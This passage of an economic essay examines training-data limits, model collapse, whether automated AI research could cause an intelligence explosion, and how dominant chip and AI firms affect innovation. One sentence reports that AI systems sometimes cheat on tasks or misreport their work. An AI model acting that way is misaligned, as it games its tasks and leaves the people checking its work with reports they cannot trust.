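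A rough calculation reproduces the forecast. In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the estimated stock. A common rule for using compute efficiently is to increase the amount of text in proportion to the square root of training compute. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, text use grows about 2.1-fold a year and reaches 300 trillion tokens in four years, around 2028. Using either end of the uncertainty range moves that date by only about a year and a half, because text use is growing so quickly.

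Running out would slow progress but not necessarily stop it. Companies could still build larger models, though each increase in compute would help less. They could also train on private documents, video, conversations with customers, and text written by other models.

Training models on text written by earlier models can erase rare facts. If a fact appears in one of every 1,000 documents, and each new model learns only from 1,000 documents written by the previous one, the fact has a 37% chance of being absent from the first batch. Once it's gone, no later model can recover it. The chance of losing it rises to about 73% after five generations and about 84% after ten. Common facts survive, so the models' output becomes more uniform and less accurate about unusual cases. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) called this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated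 data*, and observed it in a small language model repeatedly trained on its own output. Keeping 10% of the original human text in each round greatly reduced the damage.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that collapse depends on replacing old data with new. When they kept the human text and added each generation's output to it, errors stopped growing. Companies hold large collections of human text, so they can avoid the worst case. But keeping old text doesn't supply new facts. To get new facts from a model, somebody or something has to check which of its new statements are true.

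### Whether human judgement sets a ceiling

A model that only imitated people would have trouble surpassing the best of them, although it could combine what many experts know. Training on people's ratings weakens this limit because it's often easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. A reader who can't write a good novel can still tell which of two is better. Such training can therefore take a model beyond its raters' skill, as long as they can still tell good answers from bad.

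Past that point, Condorcet's theorem works in reverse. If a wrong answer looks so convincing that each rater has only a 40% chance of rejecting it, adding raters makes the majority more likely to accept it, and training teaches the model to be convincing instead of right. Raters can extend the limit by using sources, taking more time or getting help from other AI systems, but they need some way to find errors they would otherwise miss.

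For some tasks, a computer can check the answers. A model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program compares each final answer with a known one or runs the code against tests. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, sixteen attempts give it a 56% chance of at least one success. If it solves the problem once in a thousand attempts, the chance is only 1.6%, so companies need hard problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

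In *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a model this way without human worked examples or ratings. The model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%, and a majority vote over 64 of its answers to each question raised the score to 86.7%. Voting helped because many of the mistakes were random slips that differed between attempts, unlike the shared errors on Colombian law.

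In mathematics, a program can also check the reasoning itself. Lean, a proof-checking program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof to write proofs in Lean. In *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the company reported that AlphaProof solved three of that year's six problems, including one that only five contestants solved, after people had translated the problems into Lean. This kind of training is limited by what the checker can verify, which can be far beyond what its users could do themselves.

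The 15 models tested on Colombian law show how much a reliable checker could add. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, so a checker that always recognised the right answer would have raised the group's score to that level from 84.3%. But nobody has such a checker for legal advice, and even in programming, code can pass every test and still contain a security hole. A diagnosis may take months to confirm, and people can disagree for decades about whether an economic policy worked. AI research falls somewhere in between, because a program can measure whether a new training method improved a model's score but can't easily measure whether the score reflects anything important.

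## Whether AI research can speed itself up

AI companies have good reason to hand their own research to AI, because much of it is programming and each new model can help build the next. Better chips have similarly helped engineers design better chips for decades, but this kind of feedback doesn't guarantee that progress will speed up. Progress accelerates by itself only if the help from each new model grows faster than the remaining problems get harder.

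### One lap of the research loop

Suppose a laboratory finds a method that raises algorithmic efficiency by 1%. It can now train a slightly more capable model on the same chips. That model helps with research, and the extra research raises efficiency again. If the second gain is larger than 1%, the next round brings an even larger gain.

Cunningham and colleagues express this as a formula. As before, A is algorithmic efficiency, A′ is the rate at which it improves, and C is AI ability. R is research effort, which combines human researchers, AI researchers and computing for experiments. The percentage growth of A speeds up only if a 1% rise in A raises A′ by more than 1%. It can do so directly, because past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find, or through better models that add research effort. The condition is therefore

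ε(A′,A) + ε(A′,R) × ε(R,C) × ε(C,A) > 1.

Subtracting ε(A′,A) from both sides and dividing by 1 − ε(A′,A) gives

[ε(A′,R) / (1 − ε(A′,A))] × ε(R,C) × ε(C,A) > 1.

The part in square brackets is the return to research, the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. The other two terms measure how much research effort rises with ability and how much ability rises with efficiency. The division works only if ε(A′,A) is below one, and economists have found that it is in industries from farming to semiconductors.

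### Working the numbers

When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the return to research equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that efficiency triples each year. Laboratory staff and the world's stock of AI chips have each grown at roughly the same pace, so the return is about ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. If research effort had grown ninefold a year for the same progress, the return would be 0.5.

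The ability gained from efficiency comes from the ECI. A tenfold rise in effective compute adds about 15 points, which means that a 1% rise adds about 0.065 points. (Cunningham and colleagues treat each point as multiplying ability by e, about 2.72, which makes the elasticity 6.5.) There is almost no direct evidence on how much research effort a more capable model adds, so they calculate how much it would have to add:

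1 × 0.15 × 6.5 ≈ 1.

Each ECI point must therefore raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the older model came out in February 2025, studies had not yet shown that AI clearly helped engineers. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. If all of that gain came from the 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9% (ln 4 / 16 = 0.087). Meeting the condition would have required about a twelvefold gain.

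At 9% a point, a 1% rise in efficiency leads to a further rise of about 0.56%. This loop speeds up progress but can't keep it accelerating. Revenue spent on training compute could make up the difference, since adding its effect, roughly estimated earlier at 0.45, brings the total to about one. Both the 0.56 and the 0.45 are probably too high.

The fourfold figure is the weakest part of the calculation. Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely an overestimate, because engineers were judging their own productivity. Technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4% per point. Engineering is also only part of research, so a fourfold gain in engineering should produce a smaller gain in research.

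But the 15% threshold could be too high. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic progress is tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point. A 3.2-fold gain over the 16 points would then be enough. The engineers' estimate, taken at face value, would mean the condition already holds.

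An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose Claude made research 1.5 times as productive after the first ten points and four times as productive after all 16. The last six points would then have added about 16% each, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

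### If AI did all the research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers a case in which AI could do all the research on AI software while the supply of chips stayed fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort then grows in proportion to efficiency, so whether AI research speeds itself up depends only on the return to research, which Eth and Davidson call r.

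In one toy example, an AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency. After two months, the AI therefore does the work of two researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the next two take 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, the next two take 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and the whole infinite series of doublings would end after eight months.

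Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table applies this formula, starting with a doubling that takes one month, to Eth and Davidson's estimate for image recognition, where r is most likely 1.4 and plausibly between 0.8 and 2.4.

| Return to research (r) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
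| 0.8 | 119% | 25 months |
| 1 | 100% | 10 months |
| 1.4 | 82% | 4.8 months |
| 2.4 | 67% | 3.0 months |

The evidence for a single field is thus consistent with both a fizzle and an explosion. Even a fizzle could be fast, since Forethought calculates that with r at 0.7, software would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year.

Central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing AI needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical formulas. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite newer estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, though the uncertainty range extends below one in two of them. Using the average of the central estimates and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months, they calculate that progress would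 become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

These estimates may be too high. They come from years when computing power was also growing quickly, so some gains that researchers attribute to software may have depended on more chips. They also measure how efficiently companies can train models, whereas the number of AI researchers that a fixed set of chips can run depends on how efficiently the models run. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which could make them too low.

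The initial AI workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. If a researcher's daily work takes 500,000 tokens, that would match the output of 20 million researchers, although the true number could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that AI with expert ability will need no more computation than current models. If it needed thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

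### How long each generation takes

For each doubling to take less time than the last, the gaps between models must also keep shrinking. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the "generation time". He shows that however much ability each generation gains, ability can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time falls toward zero.

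Suppose each generation takes three months and multiplies ability by the square of the previous factor: 2, 4, 16, 256. Ability would rise about 33,000-fold in a year but remain finite at every date. Ord points out that the usual economic models leave out such growth, which is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, because they assume that progress depends on a fixed power of ability. In those models, any growth faster than exponential becomes infinite at some finite date.

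Large training runs can take three months or more, which slows the cycle of each AI model helping to build the next. Companies could shorten this cycle by repeatedly improving a model without retraining it from scratch, or by using more efficient training methods. So although a minimum time between generations would rule out infinite growth, it wouldn't necessarily give people enough time to foresee or steer what happened.

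### Laboratories that run away together

Burtsev separates two parts of the loop that the other models combine. His reproduction number is

R = χ × a / σ,

where a is how much a gain in ability could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing and reaches the next model, and σ is how much harder the remaining problems become. (This R is not research effort.) Small improvements grow from one generation to the next if R is above one and die away if it is below.

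Suppose a gain in ability makes research 3% more productive, half of that benefit reaches the next model, and the remaining problems become 2% harder. R is then 3 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.75. If the laboratory learned to check AI-written work faster, so that 80% of the benefit reached the next model, R would rise to 1.2 without any change in the model's intelligence. Slow human review, which held back the software company with the doubling target, could therefore determine whether a laboratory's progress amplifies itself.

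In Burtsev's basic model, buying more chips or hiring more people speeds up progress but doesn't change R, so rapid progress is poor evidence that the loop has become self-amplifying. Progress can also be slow after the loop becomes self-amplifying. With R at 1.2 and six months between generations, an improvement takes at least 1.9 years to double in size, so a laboratory could cross the threshold without anyone noticing.

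Laboratories can also cross it together by sharing discoveries, as in the earlier example of two laboratories. If every laboratory retains a fraction k of each gain and passes a fraction m to each of the others, the reproduction number for n laboratories is

k + (n − 1) × m.

With k at 0.7, no laboratory would run away alone, but two would run away together if each passed on more than 0.3 of its gains to the other. Four laboratories would run away together if each passed on more than 0.1 of its gains to each of the others.

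Burtsev also simulated three ways of organising the field. Without feedback from AI to research, AI takes 24 years to reach broad human-level ability in his model, so the differences between the rows matter more than the dates.

| Organisation | Research effort | Years to broad human-level ability | Further years to far greater ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories that share little | 1.0 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
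| Open laboratories that share a lot | 0.8 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Rival blocs of countries | 1.2 | 9.0 | 4.5 |

The open laboratories put in the least effort but progress fastest once AI reaches human level. Burtsev chose these numbers to illustrate how sharing works, and nobody has measured k or m for real laboratories. The simulations also assume that each approach to AI has a limited supply of improvements. As the improvements run out, σ rises and R falls below one again, until someone finds a new approach.

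### Harder ideas and the complexity brake

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Agricultural research spending in rich countries rose by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields slowed. Moore's law has also taken more and more research effort to sustain. Replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't solve the problem, because the remaining discoveries are themselves harder to make.

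Estimates of r already account for this difficulty, and most are still above one. Progress can speed up even as ideas get harder to find, if the number of researchers grows fast enough. In the toy example that leads to an explosion, each doubling takes 50% more papers than the last, but there are twice as many researchers to write them.

Thorstad's argument is stronger when he asks how long this could continue. Chalmers defended his proportionality thesis partly by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He thought a small difference in their design abilities led to a very large difference in what they designed. Thorstad replies that this example comes from the beginning of computing, before researchers had found the easy improvements, so it can't show that returns will stay high while AI improves a thousandfold. He cites a well-known 1960 model in which world population became infinite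 by 2026. Population growth did accelerate for a while, but then it slowed.

The estimates of r have the same weakness. They describe past progress, so even if they hold for the first few doublings after full automation, they may not hold for the twentieth.

Thorstad also notes that exponentially more computing has brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather forecasts and protein folding. He argues that if intelligence rose in proportion to hardware, the increase in transistors per chip since 1972 would have made computers 33 million times more intelligent. This is a good objection to treating hardware growth as a measure of intelligence. It is weaker against Cunningham and colleagues' condition, because the choice of scale cancels out. If each ECI point stood for twice as much ability, the same gain in efficiency would add half as many points, but each point would add twice as much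 research effort.

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a related argument in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They thought superhuman software would require a detailed scientific understanding of human cognition. But the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge and complicated theories they need to explain it. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake and expected it to slow progress toward a singularity.

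Kurzweil answered the same year in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He argued that the brain's design must be much simpler than the brain itself, because the human genome holds only about 50 million bytes of information after compression. The brain could get most of its complexity by repeating the same patterns and learning from experience.

We can't infer much from the genome about how long it will take to understand the brain, because a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to analyse. But language models have undermined a different part of Allen and Greaves's argument, since companies built them with fairly simple learning rules and huge amounts of text, without first explaining human thought. Complexity may still slow research, but if it does, that should show up as a low r.

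### Whether experiments need more chips

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need computing power. If chips are scarce, millions of AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. How much this would slow research depends on how easily careful thought can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power.

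Under the weak-link formula, unlimited AI labour would raise research effort by only 50% if labour is a third of research spending and the elasticity is 0.5. If the elasticity is 0.8 instead, research effort would rise about fivefold. At one or above, there is no fixed limit to the increase.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries over those years, so the paper looked at how far the companies shifted toward computing. The estimate was 2.58, which would mean that chips are not a serious bottleneck.

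They then assumed that useful experiments have to be close in size to a company's largest models. Those models grew so fast that such experiments became more expensive, even though computing became cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that thought can't replace experiments at all.

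The data aren't enough to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research computing was always a third of training computing, which amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

Forethought argues that better algorithms ease the chip problem because each experiment then needs less computing. However, this doesn't help if experiments must keep pace with the largest models. The same algorithms make the largest model more powerful for a given amount of computing, so a company can run no more experiments of comparable size than before.

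A better way around the problem would be to predict how an idea will work in a large model by testing it in small ones. Researchers already do this for some questions, but it is harder for others because some of the most important methods, including the transformer design behind modern language models, bring much larger gains at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because researchers have looked for methods that work best in large models, since those methods were the most valuable while companies kept buying more chips. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small models.

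### When AI speeds up only part of the work

AI may also be much better at some kinds of research than others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost $50 million. If AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper, the total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million. Further gains in that process barely matter until someone improves the other one. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, in which progress speeds up for a time and then slows.

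A METR experiment may offer a small test of whether AI can speed up AI research. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are weak evidence about what other agents could do.

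A lasting acceleration could also be confined to tasks whose results a computer can check. AI might then improve quickly at mathematics, programming and optimising training methods, while its research judgement or usefulness in medicine improved slowly. That could be an intelligence explosion by some measures without producing superhuman AI.

### What the laboratories report

The laboratories' own figures show that AI is taking over research work quickly. Anthropic has published the most detailed ones.

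| Measure at Anthropic | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of approved code that AI wrote | Low single digits, January 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision | 1%, March 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | About 8 times as many, spring 2026 |
| How often the model made better research decisions than people | 50%, models from 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |

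None of these figures measures how much faster research is going. Writing eight times as many lines of code may produce much less than eight times as much progress. If AI did 26% of the work without taking any human time, and the rest went no faster, output would rise by 35%, far short of the fourfold gain that the engineers reported. Some of the difference could come from AI helping people with the other 74%. Anthropic also used its own models to rate how much of the work AI had led.

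AI systems still fail at parts of AI research. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, note that GPT-6 can't complete some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can finish in hours or days. AI systems also sometimes cheat on tasks or misreport what they did, so people have to check their work.

Anthropic has not reported a sustained doubling of its rate of progress. METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration is uncertain and covers only a few months, and even a lasting gain of that size could come from more chips and staff. To show that AI research was speeding itself up, Anthropic would need to separate AI's contribution from that of added chips and staff, and show that each new model contributed more than the last.

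Spending may be one way to measure that contribution. If a laboratory divides its budget efficiently, a 1% increase in AI labour raises research effort by 1% multiplied by AI labour's share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite older estimates which imply that one ECI point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30% more copies of a model. If AI labour were a tenth of the budget, each point would add only 1.5 to 3% to research effort. Reaching the 15% threshold would require AI labour to be at least half the budget.

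OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. It did not say what the share was, so the increase could have been from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

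## A few dominant firms

Only a handful of companies can afford to run AI research on OpenAI's scale, and they all depend on even fewer chip suppliers. A dominant firm can slow progress by investing less than it would if it had strong rivals, or by refusing to sell something others need. But its profits can also pay for research that no small firm could afford.

### The replacement effect

Suppose a monopolist earns $100 million from its product and could develop a better one that would earn $120 million. Because the new product would replace the old one, the company would gain only $20 million. A newcomer with nothing to replace would gain the full $120 million. If development costs $50 million, only the newcomer has a reason to invest.

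The economist Kenneth Arrow made this argument in *Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), and later economists named it the replacement effect. He analyzed inventions that lower the cost of production, where a monopolist has less to gain partly because it sells less. Suppose a unit of AI work costs $60 to provide, customers would take 100 units if it were free, and each dollar added to the price loses one sale. Competing firms charge $60 and sell 40 units in total. An inventor who cuts the cost to $50 can charge them a royalty of $10 per unit and collect $400.

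A monopolist in the same market would charge $80, sell 20 units and make a profit of $400. With the cheaper method it would charge $75, sell 25 units and make $625. The invention would raise its profit by $225, just over half of what the inventor collects in the competitive market.

Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent. He considered a monopoly closer to competition if it was temporary and new firms could displace it with their own inventions. AI laboratories fit this second case, since they rarely stay in first place for long.

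### When a rival could enter

In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied to Arrow that a monopolist has much more to gain from an invention if a newcomer would otherwise make it. In the earlier example, competition from a newcomer might cut the monopolist's profit from $100 million to $30 million.

| Firm | Profit with the new product | Profit without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolist that no one can challenge | $120 million | $100 million | $20 million |
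| Newcomer that would take the whole market | $120 million | $0 | $120 million |
| Monopolist that would otherwise face a newcomer | $120 million | $30 million | $90 million |

The threatened monopolist also invests if doing so costs $50 million, and it may even outspend the newcomer. The newcomer might earn only $80 million from sharing the market, so it would spend at most that much to get in, while the monopolist would spend up to $90 million to keep it out.

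The threat has to be fairly serious, though, for the investment to be worthwhile. If the newcomer's chance of success is p, the monopolist expects to earn 100 − 70p without the new product, and investing raises that by 20 + 70p. That increase exceeds the cost of 50 only if p is above 43%.

Gilbert and Newbery also assumed that whoever spends most is certain to win a patent, and that the patent blocks every other way into the market. *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (Salant, 1982) showed that a newcomer that is better at research always wins the race if firms can sell patent rights. Jennifer Reinganum's *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* showed that when success is uncertain, a monopolist invests less than its challenger if the invention would make the old technology worthless.

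In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of this debate, Gilbert (2006) adds that a monopolist may gain more than a newcomer from a new product if it can keep selling the old one too. AI companies do this when they offer a cheap older model to some customers and an expensive new one to others. But they can't be sure that the largest budget will produce the best model, and rivals soon copy many of their methods. A dominant laboratory would therefore have good reason to fear newcomers but couldn't reliably shut them out.

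### Large firms and costly research

The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that large firms were often better placed to innovate than firms in perfectly competitive markets. They have steadier funds for research and, where patents are weak, can capture more of its benefit. Arrow accepted part of this, noting that a corporation with many small research projects insures itself because it can survive the failure of any one of them.

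Size also makes some research more profitable. If a $1 billion project cuts the cost of running AI models by 10%, a company that spends $20 billion a year on running them recovers the money in six months. A company that spends $1 billion a year needs ten years. Gilbert found modest evidence for this advantage in research that improves production methods. For new products, he found little evidence that monopoly helps and some evidence that competition does.

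Costly research can concentrate a market. If AI companies together have $30 billion a year available for training, at most three can spend $10 billion each. A market may therefore have three big laboratories because training is expensive, so we can't conclude from their size and progress that their size caused the progress.

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, found an inverted-U relationship in which innovation was highest at moderate levels of competition. They studied 311 British companies in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those cited by later patents, and measured competition by how low profits were relative to sales.

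In their model, stronger competition pushes firms with similar technology to innovate to escape it, since a small advantage lets them earn more than their rivals. A firm that is far behind has less reason to catch up, because stronger competition would take away more of its profits once it did.

Aghion and colleagues estimate that innovation peaks when profits, after the cost of capital, are about 5% of sales. Their fitted curve implies about 36% less innovation when profits are 10% of sales, and about 44% less when they are zero. To check that innovation wasn't driving competition instead, they used changes in competition that came from privatisation, European trade rules and antitrust decisions, and found a similar curve. When they measured innovation by research spending, for which they had far fewer data, the curve had the same shape but wasn't statistically significant.

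The numbers for British industry are little help in placing AI companies on such a curve, but the mechanism is more useful. The leading laboratories are close together in ability, and competition should encourage innovation most among firms in that position. A small laboratory that is years behind may reasonably give up training frontier models.

### Who controls each layer

Concentration varies a great deal along the chain that leads from a chip factory to a finished product.

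| Layer | Leading firms | What they could hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that make chips | ASML | Machines for printing the finest circuits |
| Chip manufacturing | TSMC | Factory capacity |
| AI chips (accelerators) | Nvidia, with AMD and Google among its challengers | Chips, or an early place in the queue |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Computing time for rival laboratories |
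| Frontier models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Access to their best models |
| Applications | Many, including Cursor and Claude Code | Access to customers and their data |

The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which chipmakers use for the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to manufacture chips for Nvidia and several of its competitors. A laboratory that switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's may therefore still depend on TSMC.

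The large cloud companies have mixed incentives because they build their own models and also rent computers to other laboratories. If chips are scarce, a cloud company can give its own researchers priority, but it loses the rent and may drive a large customer to a competitor.

Applications are the easiest layer to enter because a new company can rent a model instead of training one, but still needs a laboratory willing to supply the model.

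#### TSMC's caution

In *AI in 2026* (2025), the investor David Cahn argues that TSMC and ASML have monopolistic positions and that nobody can force them to expand. He cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who pointed out in October 2025 that TSMC's revenue had grown by 50% since 2022 while its capital spending had grown by only 10%. TSMC was investing about 27% less per dollar of revenue than in 2022, which Thompson calls the "TSMC Brake".

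A chipmaker has good reason to be careful about adding capacity, because a factory takes years to build and demand may fall before it opens. Suppose a $20 billion factory would bring in $30 billion if demand for AI holds and $5 billion if it collapses. A chipmaker that would otherwise lose those sales to competitors should build if it thinks demand has more than a 60% chance of holding.

A monopolist can be more cautious. Customers it turns away have nowhere else to go, so some will wait. If the waiting customers would bring it $8 billion of profit without the new factory, the monopolist should build only if the chance is above 88%. This is Arrow's replacement effect applied to factories, since part of the new factory's earnings would replace profit the company could expect anyway.

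Thompson's comparison can't show how much of TSMC's caution comes from its market position and how much from ordinary fear of a bust. It also predates TSMC's budget for 2026. Cahn notes that suppliers without market power, such as the many companies that make generators and cooling units for data centres, may also cause delays. They face the same risk of building factories for demand that doesn't last.

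### What happened when Bell opened its patents

AT&T's telephone monopoly, the Bell System, shows how a dominant firm can produce important inventions and also hold back other people's. Its research arm, Bell Labs, employed 6,000 people in 1950 and developed the transistor, the solar cell and the laser. Bell could afford to support basic science without knowing which parts would be useful.

In 1949 the US government sued to separate AT&T from its equipment maker, Western Electric, which had more than 90% of the market. The Defense Department lobbied against a break-up, and the case ended in 1956 with a milder settlement, a consent decree. The decree required AT&T to license all its existing patents free of charge and stay out of industries other than telecommunications. This opened 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all US patents in force.

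Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, compared Bell's patents with similar patents from other companies. They found a lasting increase in inventions that built on Bell's work, but only outside telecommunications. Their 2017 working paper put the increase at 17% over the first five years. Most of it came from start-ups and individual inventors, whose inventions building on Bell's work rose by 32%, compared with about 6% for large, old companies.

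Access to customers probably explains the difference between industries. Bell's local telephone companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A competitor could use Bell's patents to design a better telephone but had hardly anyone to sell it to. In electronics, where Bell didn't control the market, newcomers could sell what they invented. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore credited the antitrust suit with letting the independent semiconductor industry get started.

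Citations count how often later inventors built on a patent, so the 17% doesn't measure how much faster technology advanced. Bell was also a regulated monopoly whose permitted profits depended on its investment, which may explain why its own research suffered little when it lost its patent rights. An AI company might cut its research much more if a government made it give away its models.

### Buying up rivals

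A monopolist can also remove a competitor by buying it, and may then have little reason to finish the competitor's product. In the earlier example, the monopolist earns $30 million if the newcomer enters. If it buys the newcomer and spends $50 million to finish the product, it is left with $70 million before paying for the purchase. If it abandons the product instead, it keeps its original $100 million. That is $70 million more than it would earn if the newcomer entered, so it would pay up to that much for the newcomer. The newcomer would have made only $30 million after development costs, so it has good reason to accept.

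Companies do sometimes buy a competitor to end its project, but most acquisitions have other purposes. In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma estimated that 5.3 to 7.4% of the drug-company acquisitions in their sample served to end a competing project. Ending a project this way may be harder in AI, where engineers can leave and start another company without needing the old one's patent.

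Nvidia's $20 billion deal with the chip start-up Groq in December 2025 removed a potential competitor. Tom's Hardware reports in *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face* (2026) that several of Groq's key staff, including its chief executive, moved to Nvidia. Nvidia also kept using Groq's technology. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department has looked into whether Nvidia offered more of its scarce AI chips to customers who also bought Groq processors and networking equipment. If it did, a rival with a better processor could still lose sales, because its customers would have to wait longer for Nvidia's chips.

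#### Nvidia and Hugging Face

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, for about $12.93 billion. More than 18 million people use the site and have shared at least 3 million models, according to company figures in UA.News's *US DOJ reviews Nvidia's $12.9bn Hugging Face deal* (2026). Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

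Nvidia would gain from keeping the site open to every model, because people who download models need chips to run them, but it has less reason to help them use AMD's or Google's chips. If the site's tools worked best on Nvidia's hardware, a rival with a better chip could have trouble finding customers, much as Bell's competitors did. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that the site will stay open to other companies' chips and clouds, as Asianet Newsable reports in *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face* (2026).

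NDTV's unnamed sources say the Justice Department has asked whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI. The questions come alongside a wider investigation of Nvidia, which began under President Biden and has also covered its purchases of the software companies Run:ai and SchedMD. The department may take no action, and the inquiry is not evidence that Nvidia has harmed competition.

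### Cutting off access

SpaceX, which had already absorbed the AI laboratory xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of the coding tool Cursor on 14 August 2026. Cursor lets programmers choose among models from different laboratories. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the final date. OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to follow its terms of service, given its experience with Elon Musk's other companies.

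OpenAI complained, among other things, that xAI had trained its models on the output of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. Musk had admitted this in court, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). Pulling its models from Cursor could thus protect OpenAI's research from a competitor as well as deny a competitor's customers a product.

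OpenAI's decision to end Cursor's access to its models is likely to have little effect on programmers. Cursor's chief executive said that OpenAI's models handled about 5% of its traffic, and Anthropic promised more computing power for Cursor's users. According to International Business Times's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* (2026), programmers could still use OpenAI's models through their own accounts or cloud services. If one laboratory had supplied 95% of the traffic and no other model was nearly as good, the same decision could have ruined Cursor.

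Anthropic has also cut off customers. It restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025 amid reports that OpenAI might buy the company, and ended OpenAI's own access two months later, according to AI Central's *Access Revoked* (2026). Its terms forbid customers to use its models to build competing AI systems. A supplier may start to see an application company as a competitor, and that risk grows as the laboratories release more products of their own.

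### Proprietary software and open-weight models

Some people blame slow progress on secrecy more than on size. Keith Curtis, a former Microsoft programmer, touched on this in *Software and the Singularity* (2010), an essay on the Lifeboat Foundation's blog. He mentioned proprietary AI software in only one sentence, where he wrote that AI code was either proprietary or the work of small teams. He mainly argued that computers were already fast enough for the benefits of a singularity and that only the software was missing.

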